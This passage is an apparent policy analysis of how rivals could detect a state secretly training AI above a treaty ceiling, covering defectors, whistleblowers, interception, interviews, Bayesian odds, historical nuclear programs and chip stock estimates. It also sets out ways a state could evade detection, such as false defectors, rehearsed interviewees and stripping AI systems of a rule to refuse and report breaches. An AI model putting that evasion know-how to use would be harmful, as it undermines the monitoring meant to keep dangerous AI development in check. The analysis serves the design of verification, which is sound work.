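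A state that replaces researchers with AI systems needs a capable model and chips to run it. A program with 10,000 H100e can easily spare the 20 to 30 needed to run a copy of DeepSeek's V4-Pro. If the state wants a better model owned by a foreign company, it can use the company's service, where automatic filters could flag its requests, or steal the weights. Scher doubts that company security would stop a well-resourced state from stealing them.

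Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem in verifying a ban on AI research, because AI systems could end up doing the research. Today a secret project needs both experts and chips, but eventually chips might be enough. He adds that inspectors could monitor AI systems more closely than they could monitor people, because this raises fewer legal and moral objections. At declared data centers, inspectors could require AI systems to refuse to help with a breach and to report the request. A state could remove this behavior, but whoever removed it would be another possible witness.

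### Agents, defectors and whistleblowers

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty body that would rely mainly on governments' own intelligence services. The International Atomic Energy Agency has likewise often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Countries without strong services could rely on the United States and China to watch each other.

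An agent among the researchers could reveal the most, including the site, the planned size of the run and the date it should finish. An agent who works for a supplier might provide only an address, but that could be enough for a rival to request an inspection. Scher suggests offering asylum to defectors and their families, and running sting operations in which officers pose as recruiters or buyers for a secret project to see who accepts. The stings would mostly catch private helpers such as chip dealers, and foreign officers would find them much harder to run inside a closed state.

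A state can defend itself by choosing staff with relatives at home, housing them at the site and monitoring their calls. It can also send false defectors, whose stories waste a rival's time and make the next genuine defector harder to believe.

Whistleblowers come forward without being recruited. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of well-known cases between 1978 and 2020. At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organization they exposed, and at least 87% seemed to have acted partly for moral reasons. Money was a motive in 27% of the cases, although rewards were rarely available. Employers or others retaliated against 57% to 67% of them, and four of the 30 received death threats.

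The sample includes only whistleblowers whose reports succeeded, and 73% of the cases were American, so it is weak evidence of how often staff in a closed state would speak up. It does show that secret government work produces whistleblowers, since intelligence was the most common field, with a fifth of the cases. Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their own organization. In a secret state program, an internal complaint would probably reach the security service.

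Reports can also come too late. In the 19 cases where the wrongdoing was continuous and had a known end, it lasted a median of about three years, and in a quarter of them it lasted eight years or more. A program aiming for 10^25 FLOP could finish in under three years, while one aiming for 10^27 would take three years or more, which leaves more time for someone to speak up.

Beri and Baker recommend financial rewards, legal protection and anonymous reporting for whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, according to Scher. But a government caught training in secret may never pay a penalty, so the parties to an agreement would have to fund the rewards. Protection would mean asylum, because US employment law can't help someone in another country.

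A whistleblower also needs a safe way to make contact. Scher and Thiergart propose reporting channels that even intense state surveillance can't block or trace. Wasil, Reed and colleagues warn in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) that a determined state might cut employees off from inspectors, and suggest regular face-to-face meetings. These meetings can work at declared companies and laboratories, but inspectors can't meet the staff of a site they don't know about.

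Scher and colleagues hope that people inside a secret program would report it because they fear superintelligence. This is plausible, since moral motives were common in Beri and Baker's sample. But a government can avoid recruiting people with such fears, and employees who believe the rival is also cheating may feel that keeping quiet is the moral choice.

### Interception, hacking and money

A rival could intercept communications (signals intelligence) or break into computers (cyber intelligence) to get the program's purchase orders, staff lists or training records. Training records would be the most valuable, because they show how large the training run is.

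The usual defense against hacking is to keep the training computers off any outside network and carry files in and out by hand. This works best for a program in a single building, because sites that train one model together have to exchange updates over lines that a rival might monitor. Suppliers, contractors and relatives are easier to hack than the program itself. If a security officer emails a builder about the site's cooling, a rival can get that email by hacking the builder, without breaking into the data center.

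Arms control treaties since the 1970s have allowed the parties to monitor each other by national technical means, such as satellites, and forbidden them to interfere with that monitoring. A similar clause in an AI agreement could protect satellites, but no government is likely to leave its networks open to foreign hackers.

Investigators can trace payments through financial intelligence and goods through customs records. Scher suggests that agencies look for chip rentals and unusual hiring, and Wasil and colleagues suggest that banks report unusual purchases of AI hardware. They cite a case from the early 2010s in which a bank's report of suspicious activity uncovered an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. Investigators could also compare a country's chip imports with what its declared data centers need.

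A state that buys chips abroad can route payments through shell companies, but it still has to deal with foreign sellers and often with foreign banks. In the smuggling cases, investigators traced such purchases, though often years later. If the state buys domestic chips in its own currency through its own banks, foreign agencies may see no transaction. Wasil and colleagues also list local manufacture and the use of older chips as ways around customs checks. Financial and customs records are therefore much stronger evidence against a state that depends on imports than against one with its own chip industry.

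### Interviews

Inspectors could ask researchers and officials where they work and what they have done since the agreement took effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. Scher and Thiergart propose holding interviews in neutral places, with guarantees of privacy and safety. Scher suggests that an official from the researcher's own country might oversee the conversation to prevent abuse, but this oversight would also discourage the researcher from saying anything the government wants to hide.

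Interviews help most when inspectors choose whom to interview. If a rival state's list includes 200 specialists who have dropped out of view, the inspected state has to let them appear and lie, or explain why they can't come. People who claim to work on the same harmless project can easily contradict each other about details. But the state can rehearse them, send only the most reliable ones, or claim, perhaps truthfully, that the others do military work unrelated to AI.

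Lie detectors would help little at this scale. Scher notes that the CIA and the NSA require polygraph tests, although scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. Suppose inspectors tested 10,000 researchers, 200 of them from the secret program, with a machine that flagged 80% of liars and 10% of honest people. It would flag 160 members of the program and 980 innocent people. The results might help inspectors decide whom to question again, but they could not support an accusation.

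### Do large secrets leak?

People who expect a secret program to leak point to the number of people and the years involved. Suppose each person who knows enough to expose the program has the same chance p of doing so in a year, independently of the others. If n people keep the secret for t years, the chance that at least one of them exposes it is

1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

Nobody knows p for an AI program, so the table tries two values.

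| People who know | Duration | Chance of a leak if p is 1 in 1,000 | Chance of a leak if p is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 years | 10% | 1% |
| 400 | 2 years | 55% | 8% |
| 1,500 | 5 years | 99.9% | 53% |

Evading other checks requires more people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a state needs people to find a weakness in its chips or change their design if it wants to tamper with them. A hardware expert interviewed for that report said that many people in a chipmaking company would normally learn of a design change, because it requires several approvals and physical tests. A state that hides a data center underwater may have to hire one of the few companies with experience building them. People who helped set chips aside before the agreement, when doing so was legal, could also expose the program after the agreement takes effect.

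The opposing argument is that a state can lower p by vetting staff, watching them and threatening severe punishment for talking. It can also reduce n by dividing the work into compartments, so that buyers don't know the site and technicians don't know the purpose of the run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges that a small, vetted and closely watched group could defeat whistleblower schemes and interviews. Staff members' decisions to leak are also not independent. If one security service screens and frightens everyone, a program with 400 people may be little more likely to leak than one with 200. Some secret weapons programs have leaked early, and others have stayed secret for years.

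The argument from staff numbers seems convincing for the program aiming for 10^27 FLOP, which needs hundreds or thousands of people for several years. It is much weaker for a 10^25 FLOP program run by a closed state. If the state prepares everything before signing, it needs only about six weeks afterwards, which leaves little time for anyone to have second thoughts.

A leak also has to reach someone who believes it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* cites evidence that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI progress. An agency may accept a defector's false report because it expects a secret program, or dismiss a true one because many earlier reports were false.

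### AI on both sides of the search

AI lets intelligence agencies analyze more of what they collect. Scher and Thiergart suggest using trusted AI systems to search large amounts of data, such as surveillance video, for violations. An agency could also use AI to translate intercepted messages, compare customs declarations with company accounts, and check every week whether each of 10,000 researchers is still employed and publishing. Doing this by hand would require a large staff. But AI can't analyze conversations that weren't recorded or files on computers the agency hasn't accessed.

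The state running the program can use the same tools to search its employees' messages for signs of doubt, or to write plausible papers and social media posts under the names of scientists who have secretly joined the program. Using AI to do the research also reduces the number of people who know about the program. If a program of 10^25 FLOP needs only 50 people to know its purpose, the chance of a leak over two years falls from 55% to 10% at the higher leak rate in the table.

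Better analysis probably helps intelligence agencies most against large programs, because these leave many small traces to connect. Replacing staff with AI does the most to hide small programs, since human sources may be the only way to find them.

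## Estimating the odds of detection

Nobody has measured how often any method would catch a state breaking a ceiling. Analysts can still work out how several methods combine, compare the result with past secret weapons programs, and find out which assumptions matter most.

### When methods fail together

Suppose a rival has a 20% chance each year of noticing the missing chips, a 25% chance of spotting the site, a 20% chance of hearing from an insider, and a 20% chance of intercepting a revealing message or payment. These are made-up numbers. If the four methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that a program escapes all of them for t years is

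[(1 − 0.20) × (1 − 0.25) × (1 − 0.20) × (1 − 0.20)]^t = 0.384^t

Over two years, four mediocre methods together have about an 85% chance of detecting the program. Koopmanschap and Barten also say that combining independent methods raises the chance of detection.

Detection methods are unlikely to be independent in practice. A government that picks a site under a dam to defeat both images and power records probably also vets its staff and keeps its computers off the network. Suppose there is an even chance that security is good enough to cut each method's chance of detecting the program to 5% a year. With that security, the program has a 0.95^8, or 66%, chance of going undetected for two years. With ordinary security, the chance is still 15%. The rival doesn't know which kind of program it faces, so its estimate is the average of the two, 41%.

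The table shows how that 41% changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Chance of escaping for two years |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| One method improves from 20% to 40%, but only against ordinary security | 37% |
| The rival adds a fifth method (20%, or 5% against good security) | 35% |
| One 20% method works just as well against good security | 31% |
| The chance of good security is 25% instead of 50% | 28% |
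| The chance of good security is 75% instead of 50% | 53% |

A rival gains little by doubling the success rate of one method, because most of the 41% chance of escaping detection comes from the case where security is good. That case contributes 33 percentage points (half of 66%), so getting better only at catching careless programs can never push the total below 33%. The rival gains more from one method that good security can't weaken, possibly foreign chip sellers' records or old satellite images.

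The dependence also makes long searches less productive. The rival has a 40% chance of finding the program in the first year. If it has found nothing after two years, a program that exists probably has good security (an 82% chance), and the rival's chance of finding it in the third year is only 26%. With four independent methods, the yearly chance would stay at 62%, and the program would have less than a 1% chance of still being secret after five years. The calculation with an even chance of good security puts that figure at 18%.

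### Reading a doubtful sign, or no sign at all

Bayes' rule tells a rival how far a doubtful sign should change its mind:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the sign if there is a program ÷ chance of the sign if there is none)

Suppose an agency thinks there is a 10% chance that a state has a secret program, or odds of 1 to 9. It then finds a plain building that draws 10 megawatts day and night. If it would find such a building 60% of the time when there is a program and 20% of the time when there isn't, the discovery triples the odds to 1 to 3, or a 25% chance.

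A warm roof on the same building adds almost no evidence once the agency has seen the steady load, because a cryptocurrency mine would explain both. If the agency counted the roof in full and multiplied the odds by three again, its estimate would rise to 50%, and it could make an accusation the evidence doesn't support.

A sign with hardly any innocent explanation is much stronger evidence. Suppose an insider's photographs of the racks would turn up 10% of the time if there is a program and 0.1% of the time if there isn't, because somebody forged them. The photographs would then multiply the odds of a program by 100, raising the same 10% suspicion to 92%.

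A search that finds nothing is evidence against secret training, and a better search gives stronger evidence. If an agency starts with a 10% estimate that a state is secretly training above the ceiling, two years of finding nothing with four independent methods would cut that estimate to 1.6%. If there is an even chance that the state has good security, the estimate would fall only to 4.3%. For an agency that starts at 50%, the corresponding figures are 13% and 29%. Two governments can therefore reason correctly from the same search and still disagree about whether to keep the agreement.

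### How long past secrets lasted

Secret weapons programs are the nearest thing to a record of how detection works in practice. Of the six in the table, all but the Manhattan Project either broke a treaty or evaded the inspections that came with one.

| Program | Start | Discovery | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, United States | 1942 | By 1943, by the Soviet Union | Spies in the British and American projects |
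| Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organization | 1973 | 1989 | A defector, Vladimir Pasechnik |
| Iraq's secret uranium enrichment | About 1982 | 1991 | Defeat in the Gulf War, then a defector and inspectors |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | About 2000 | 2002 | An exile opposition group |
| Al Kibar reactor, Syria | 2001 | 2007 | Photographs from inside, which Israel obtained |
| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | About 2006 | 2009 | Western intelligence agencies |

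The six programs stayed secret for a total of about 37 years, so rivals exposed them at a rate of about 16% a year. That is close to the 19% a year that four methods at 5% each would give, and far below the 62% for ordinary security. Some of the exposure dates are when the program was publicly announced, though, and agencies probably knew earlier. Western officials said in 2009 that they had been watching Fordow for years. The three programs that began in 2000 or later stayed secret for a total of 11 years, so their exposure rate was higher, at 27% a year, perhaps because satellites had improved.

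People exposed most of these secret nuclear programs. American analysts had noticed the building at Al Kibar in satellite images but could not tell what it was. Syria had hidden the reactor's shape behind false walls and cooled it with water from the Euphrates, so there was no cooling tower. In Iraq, international inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha nuclear center during the 1980s but had access only to what Iraq had declared, while scientists did undeclared work in other buildings on the same site.

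Biopreparat also gives a rough check on the idea that large secrets leak. It employed tens of thousands of people. If only 1,000 of them knew enough to expose it, they kept the secret for about 16,000 person-years before Pasechnik defected. One leak in 16,000 person-years is a lower rate than either in the earlier table. Los Alamos, where the Manhattan Project designed its bombs, had a much higher rate, with at least three of its few thousand employees spying for the Soviet Union within about three years. The difference probably has a lot to do with how each state watched its people and what it could do to their families.

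The odds of detection also depend on who is looking. Germany was at war with the United States and had good reason to look for an American bomb project, but never learned how large it was. The Soviet Union learned of the project because it had sympathizers inside.

Intelligence agencies also raise false alarms. In 1998, American agencies suspected that thousands of North Korean workers digging into a mountain at Kumchang-ri were building a secret reactor or plutonium plant. After months of negotiation, American inspectors visited in May 1999 and found unfinished, empty tunnels. North Korea digs many tunnels, so the digging should have raised the estimated odds of a secret nuclear site only slightly.

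The mistake about Iraq in 2003 did far more harm. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball had described mobile biological weapons laboratories, which he later admitted making up, and American officials mistook aluminum artillery-rocket tubes for centrifuge parts. Inspectors who returned in late 2002 carried out hundreds of visits and found no active program. American officials took this as evidence that Iraq was hiding its program well. In terms of Bayes' rule, they were assuming that a search would come up empty whether or not the program existed, which would make searching pointless. Intelligence agencies had missed Iraq's real program before 1991 and were determined not to be fooled again.

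Six cases are too few to give a precise detection rate, and the estimate of 16% a year is biased upward because the table can't include programs that nobody discovered. Adding one program that ran for 20 years without exposure would lower the rate to 11%. Four of the six programs belonged to Iraq, Iran and Syria, whose security services were much weaker than a superpower's. Of the two run by great powers, one was exposed within about a year and the other after 16 years.

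AI also differs from nuclear weapons in ways that change the odds of detection. Handling uranium sheds particles that inspectors can find years later. Inspectors found processed uranium in the soil at Al Kibar in 2008, even though Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building. A hall that held AI chips keeps no such trace once the servers are gone. An enrichment plant has few innocent uses, but millions of AI chips around the world do legal work. A state that wants to be sure its bomb works eventually tests it, which seismometers can detect, but it can test a trained model on one server. Detection is easier in one respect, because AI chips come from a handful of factories, whereas uranium ore is common.

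### The AI Futures Project's covert program

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, published in July 2026 under the title *AI 2040*, includes a model of a secret Chinese program operating alongside the proposed US–China deal. In the plan's worst case, China builds the program under a hydroelectric dam.

The model starts with the number of chips China could divert. According to the plan's supplement on covert projects, as quoted by a commenter in the AI Futures Project's follow-up discussion, a competent effort that began a year before the deal could get between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This 80% confidence interval assumes that the Americans also do their part competently. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, about ten times the 20.2 million in Koopmanschap and Barten's count, so the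 interval is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e.

The covert program in the scenario has about 500,000 H100e, or 0.25% of the total, while the median estimate is 1.5 million, or 0.75%. Both fall within that interval. They differ partly because the median doesn't yet account for detection, although it estimates what a state can take without leaving clear evidence. The interval probably covers only the diversion itself, and not the rival's further chances to find the program once it is running. According to Astral Codex Ten, 1.5% of chips would escape tracking, which would be 3 million, just above the top of the interval.

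However, the 200 million are the world's total, and only about half of them do AI research and development in the scenario. The secret program competes with that half.

The model's other main input is how much a shortage of chips slows progress. The AI Futures Project estimates that with a tenth of the computing for research, an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors) would take six times as long, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If each further tenfold cut had the same effect, then

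slowdown = 6^log₁₀(declared research chips ÷ hidden chips)

The table applies this to 100 million declared research chips.

| Hidden H100e | Ratio to declared research | Slowdown | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 1 to 33 | 15 times | 7 to 24 |
| 1.5 million | 1 to 67 | 26 times | 10 to 44 |
| 500,000 | 1 to 200 | 62 times | 18 to 120 |
| 100,000 | 1 to 1,000 | 216 times | 43 to 512 |

Astral Codex Ten reports the project's calculation that a program with the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The first row gives about the same answer if the explosion would take a year at full speed. The bottom rows are very rough because they extrapolate from a guess about one tenfold cut to two or three such cuts. They also compare the secret program with everyone else combined. A program with 500,000 H100e would be about ten times slower than a single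 company with 10 million.

In the model, the United States may notice the diversion while it is happening or find the program later. In the scenario, participants are very confident by 2040 that no secret program exists, mainly because of lie detectors and AI auditors that can examine confidential records without passing on their contents. Neither technology works reliably today, and the AI Futures Project wants people to speed up work on both. Even without them, the discussion around the plan treats discovery of a program with 500,000 H100e as very likely, though with less confidence. The chance of detection is substantial at the start, rises gradually during the 2030s, and then jumps if the new tools arrive. If they don't, later detection depends on satellites, informants and luck, as it does now.

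A secret program could progress faster than its chip count suggests, because companies publish their research methods under the plan and the program can copy any new algorithm immediately. To limit this, the plan lets computing grow while holding back algorithms, since chips don't leak the way ideas do. One critic in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement objects that somebody might still publish a far more efficient learning method, and that the plan doesn't ban researchers from sharing ideas. Another participant thinks about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large-scale computing, which would leave a small program unable to use much of the published research.

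The plan also depends on the parties eventually agreeing on whether they can prevent weight theft. The AI Futures Project lists the gains from copying a model's answers among the problems that still need work. Its team disagreed about covert programs while writing and says it is still substantially uncertain.

In the scenario, the deal begins about a year before AI systems can take over coding. A later start would favor the secret program, which could then use AI systems in place of researchers.

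### How many chips could stay hidden

Other estimates of the hidden stock use different methods and different dates, but they overlap.

| Source | H100e | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10,000 to 500,000 | A staff member's guess at what would escape monitoring |
| AI Futures Project, applied to today's stock | 20,000 to 280,000 | What a state could divert without clear evidence |
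| Koopmanschap and Barten | About 1 million | Chips nobody could trace, as an upper bound on one cluster |
| Epoch AI | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 |

MIRI's and the AI Futures Project's ranges for today's stock nearly match. Both are estimates, not measurements, and the two groups probably know each other's arguments well, so the agreement is only mild evidence that the ranges are right. Epoch AI's figure is the only one that starts from documented cases. Its lower bound is above the top of the AI Futures Project's interval for today, so a deal that worked no better than export controls would leave much more room for secret training than the AI Futures Project assumes.

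A hidden stock would also shrink as chips fail, but MIRI knows of no good estimate of how fast. If 10% of the chips failed permanently each year, 500,000 would fall to about 295,000 in five years and 174,000 in ten. A commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks most chips break after about five years of use. Failure at that rate would be a serious problem for a program that needs a decade, but much less of one for a program that needs two years. The state could also keep some chips switched off as spares.

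A state could exceed a ceiling with any of these stocks. At 35% utilization, 500,000 H100e, the top of MIRI's range, could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in 67 days. That would not necessarily give the state an important advantage over rivals who comply.

### What it could do against rivals who comply

How much a hidden program could gain depends on what its rivals are allowed to do. Under Plan A, the United States and China keep training better models in monitored data centers and raise the limit together. A hidden program with 0.25% of the world's chips would then compete with an industry that is still improving its models, and would mostly fall behind. MIRI proposes that everyone stop, which would leave the hidden program as the only one still training.

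If training were capped at 10^24 FLOP, a state with 10,000 hidden H100e could train a model within a year using 100 times the permitted computation. That lead would equal about four years of algorithmic progress if algorithms became three times as efficient each year. Under a 10^27 FLOP cap, the same chips would need nine years to reach the limit.

Participants in the AI Futures Project's discussion disagree on much the same question. One proposes a stricter halt, in which the parties destroy chip factories and many of the existing chips. He worries little about secret programs because he gives espionage a better than 70% chance of uncovering one and expects military strikes to follow. The project's side replies that a secret program with 100,000 chips would gain little under Plan A but might gain a lot under a long halt. By 2040, such a halt could leave the program with algorithms improved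 ten- to a hundredfold and a few years from automating AI research, while governments were still arguing about how to restart.

That improvement is plausible on MIRI's numbers. MIRI guesses that if the 500 most important researchers stopped frontier work, algorithms would improve at about a third of the present rate. Annual improvement would fall from threefold to 1.44-fold, which compounds to 39-fold over ten years. But that guess is for the whole field. If nobody else were publishing, a secret program would have to produce the progress itself, and a few hundred researchers with 100,000 chips might manage less.

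The same critic argues that a state would need robots, factories or new weapons to turn a better model into power, and that rivals would notice these and attack. Rivals would therefore have another chance to detect the model after training ends. The argument is strongest in a world with little computing and few robots. Under Plan A, he points out, the world has huge data centers and a large robot industry, and a state could use its secret model to plan how to seize them. He concedes that his argument fails if the model is capable enough to build decisive weapons in a basement.

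A state could use its model for hacking, persuasion or weapons design without needing factories, and the results might look like ordinary espionage or clever engineering. No one knows how large a lead such uses would require.

To reduce this uncertainty, MIRI has considered having international authorities run a closely supervised "shadow" program with as many chips as they think a cheater might have. The authorities would learn what a cheater could build and how soon. MIRI takes no firm position on the idea, because the program would itself be building the kind of system the agreement exists to prevent. Without such a program, though, the uncertainty would grow every year the agreement lasts.

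### Whether detection comes in time

The table combines the program lengths from the earlier timeline with the yearly chances above. It gives the chance that a rival detects the program before training finishes.

| Program | Time exposed | Ordinary security | Good security | Even chance of either | Rate of past programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP, prepared before signing | 6 weeks | 10% | 2% | 6% | 2% |
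| 10^25 FLOP, from getting the chips | 7 to 23 months | 43% to 84% | 11% to 33% | 27% to 58% | 10% to 29% |
| 10^27 FLOP, prepared before signing | 15 months | 70% | 23% | 46% | 20% |
| 10^27 FLOP, from getting the chips | 3 to 7 years | 94% to 99.9% | 46% to 76% | 70% to 88% | 41% to 71% |

The smaller program uses 10,000 H100e and the larger uses 100,000. The yearly chances of detection are the same for both, even though the larger program is easier to find, so the real gap between the rows is probably wider. The first row is the most worrying, because only evidence from before the agreement is likely to help.

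Detection also has to leave time for a response. Israel obtained its photographs of Al Kibar in March 2007 and bombed the reactor in September, after trying to persuade the United States to do it. Iran kept enriching uranium at Natanz and Fordow for years after the sites were exposed. If a response takes six months, a rival has to detect the program at least six months before training ends. For the smaller program, assuming an even chance that its security is good, this requirement cuts the chance of detecting it in time from 27–58% to 5–50%. For the larger one, the chance falls only from 70–88% to 65–87%.

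MIRI expects governments that really fear superintelligence to act quickly and harshly, starting with diplomacy and sanctions and going as far as destroying data centers. It argues that this threat would also deter states from cheating. Koopmanschap and Barten discuss detection but not what should follow it. Plan A relies on a mutual threat, since each of the two powers can destroy the other's AI computing.

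*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, argues that such a threat probably would not work on ambiguous evidence. In the discussion that follows it, the critic contrasts the threat with nuclear deterrence, where radar stations can see missiles in flight and each side knows that the other can see them. Evidence of a dangerous AI program would be more like a verdict from a panel of experts known for disagreeing. A government would hesitate to destroy a large part of both economies over a disputed chip count, and it would suspect that the other side might use one as a pretext. The training run would continue while the government waited for better evidence.

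## Which states could plausibly try

A rival's chance of catching a secret program depends a good deal on which state runs it. Six tests separate the states that could run one from those that could not. The numbers refer to two programs, one aiming at 10^25 FLOP with 10,000 H100e and the other at 10^27 FLOP with 100,000 H100e.

1. AI chips already held: at least 10,000 or 100,000 H100e, and preferably many times more, so that the missing ones disappear in the counting error.
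2. Ability to make more: a state with its own chip industry can replace failed chips and avoid foreign sellers' records.
3. Spare power: 10 to 15 MW at one site, or 100 to 150 MW.
4. Researchers: roughly 85 to 290, or 220 to 1,250.
5. Capacity for secrecy: how far the government can keep companies, staff, courts and journalists quiet.
6. Exposure to rival intelligence: how closely other states already watch it, and how much of its equipment passes through their hands.

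| Test | China | United States | All other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips held | About 1.8 million H100e at home and 1 million rented abroad (range for both together: 1.8 to 4.8 million) | About 15 million H100e | Up to about 4 million H100e between them |
| Making more | About 880,000 H100e from Huawei in 2026 | Nvidia's 2026 chips equal about 23 million H100e, but the processors come mostly from Taiwan | Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands each control part of the supply chain |
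| Spare power | Ample | Ample | Enough for the smaller program almost everywhere |
| Researchers | Enough for either program | The largest concentration | Enough in a handful of states |
| Secrecy | Strong | Strong for lawful classified work, weak for breaking an agreement | Varies widely |
| Exposure | High, especially for anything bought abroad | High, much of it through open sources | Usually high, above all to the United States |

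The American figure is IFP's 75% US share multiplied by a world stock of about 20 million. The last column is what remains after subtracting the American and Chinese stocks, and it includes some chips that Chinese companies rent. The split among owners is also an estimate, because Epoch AI bases it partly on Nvidia's statement that four or five customers account for about half of its data center business.

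The stock figures are also from roughly the end of 2025. If Nvidia ships 23 million H100e in 2026, it will add more in that year than the whole world held at the start of it. The US totals in the first row could then be more than twice as high by now, and China's share would have fallen.

### China's chips

Two writers at ChinaTalk estimated China's AI computing separately, and both arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. One of them counted chips by where they came from:

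| Source | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

Beijing could move only the chips in the first three rows, which total 1.8 million H100e, into a hidden hall. The smaller program would take about 0.6% of them, and the larger about 5.5%. The uncertainty about smuggled chips alone is more than a million H100e, over ten times what the larger program needs.

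Even counts of lawful sales differ. CSIS lists 790,000 A800 and H800 chips in China, while ChinaTalk counts about 237,500. Only Nvidia, which sold these chips openly, could resolve the difference from its records.

The other estimate, from ChinaTalk, starts from what Chinese companies and agencies use AI for. ChinaTalk estimates that answering requests, from chatbots to surveillance, keeps 237,000 H100e busy around the clock, which takes about 431,000 if serving chips are busy 55% of the time. Training takes another 128,000, based on DeepSeek's published figures, raised by half in case Chinese companies understate their computing. The total is about 558,000 H100e. ChinaTalk then assumes that only 20% of China's whole fleet is working at any moment, which implies a fleet of 2.8 million. Assuming 10% would give 5.6 million, and 30% would give 1.9 million.

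The match between the two estimates is less reassuring than it looks, because the 20% is a guess drawn from conversations and the calculation seems to count some idle chips twice. The 558,000 already includes chips that are waiting for work. Dividing only the running chips, about 271,000 on average including training, by 20% lowers the total to about 1.4 million. A count of known uses would also miss any unknown ones. The writer is least sure of the 45,000 H100e he allots to surveillance, industry and military-related work, because military AI "leaves essentially no public trace".

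A speech on a Chinese government website puts the country's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100e if the figure refers to 16-bit operations, and half as much if it refers to 8-bit. This is probably the closest China has come to declaring its capacity. The figure is close to ChinaTalk's for chips inside the country, but a rival trying to check it with public data would be off by several hundred thousand H100e either way.

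### China's ability to make more

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100e. At that rate, Huawei would make 10,000 H100e in four days and 100,000 in six weeks. But some of the chips would be much more useful for secret training than others, mostly because of their memory.

| Huawei chip | 2026 output | Likely memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
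| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage of answering a request, in which the chip reads the user's text, and its memory has half the bandwidth of the 910C's. The other two models would suit a training program better. Epoch AI expects the foreign stockpile used for the 910C to run out this year, which leaves the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM. At about half an H100e each, they equal around 120,000 H100e. The smaller program could take 8% of them without causing much trouble. The larger program would need more than 80%, and Chinese companies waiting for those chips would notice.

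Processor production does not limit China's output of AI chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC can process about 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that Huawei's baseline plan needs at most 20,000. SemiAnalysis is much more optimistic about Chinese output than Epoch AI, but both could be right if a memory shortage limits the number of finished chips. Checking memory therefore matters more to inspectors than counting processors, but it will get harder. About two-thirds of Huawei's 2026 chips probably use Chinese memory already, so records of foreign deliveries would not cover them, and Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM production to grow quickly by 2028.

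Treasury Secretary Bessent says Chinese companies are ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy with a license, while they build up their own suppliers, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. If that continues, a growing share of China's AI chips will be missing from foreign sellers' records.

The best Chinese models still depend on foreign hardware. Engineers at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai described Huawei's chips as about two generations behind, and one called them "less than H100", according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Chinese companies therefore train their frontier models largely through partners abroad, on Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the B200's generation). Beijing can't hide those chips, because they are in other countries. A program inside China would probably have to rely on Huawei, older Nvidia and smuggled chips, and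 would run more slowly than its total in H100e suggests.

### Power, people and control in China

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that this advantage does little for China in an open race, since industry uses nearly two-thirds of the country's electricity and the main shortage is chips. The national total hardly matters for a secret program either, because a site drawing 150 MW uses about 1.3 TWh a year, roughly one part in 7,500 of what China generates. Cheap power lets a state tolerate inefficient chips, but they give off more heat for the same work, so a hidden hall full of them would be easier to find.

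China also has enough researchers. Qian cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at one in 2025. Chinese companies pay about an eighth as much as American ones and have fewer chips for experiments. But DeepSeek trained models a few months behind the best with about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount, so a small team can get close to the frontier. Personal ties between researchers in the two countries may also expose a secret program. More than a third of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025 were of Chinese origin, and many presumably have former classmates in Chinese laboratories and would notice if those classmates stopped answering messages.

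China's government has more ways than most governments to keep such a program secret. In 2023 Xi Jinping set up the Central Science and Technology Commission, a Communist Party body that ranks above the ministries and publishes neither its budget nor its plans. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang runs it and, according to CSIS, also leads the group that steers money and mergers in the chip industry. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) describes how the military draws on civilian AI, so a company doing unexplained work for the state would not look strange.

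Beijing's control over companies has limits, however. Laboratory heads told Asia Society that the government had not pressed them to stop publishing their models, although it was reportedly considering export restrictions on the best ones. If it wanted 100,000 H100e, it would be taking them from companies that already have too few.

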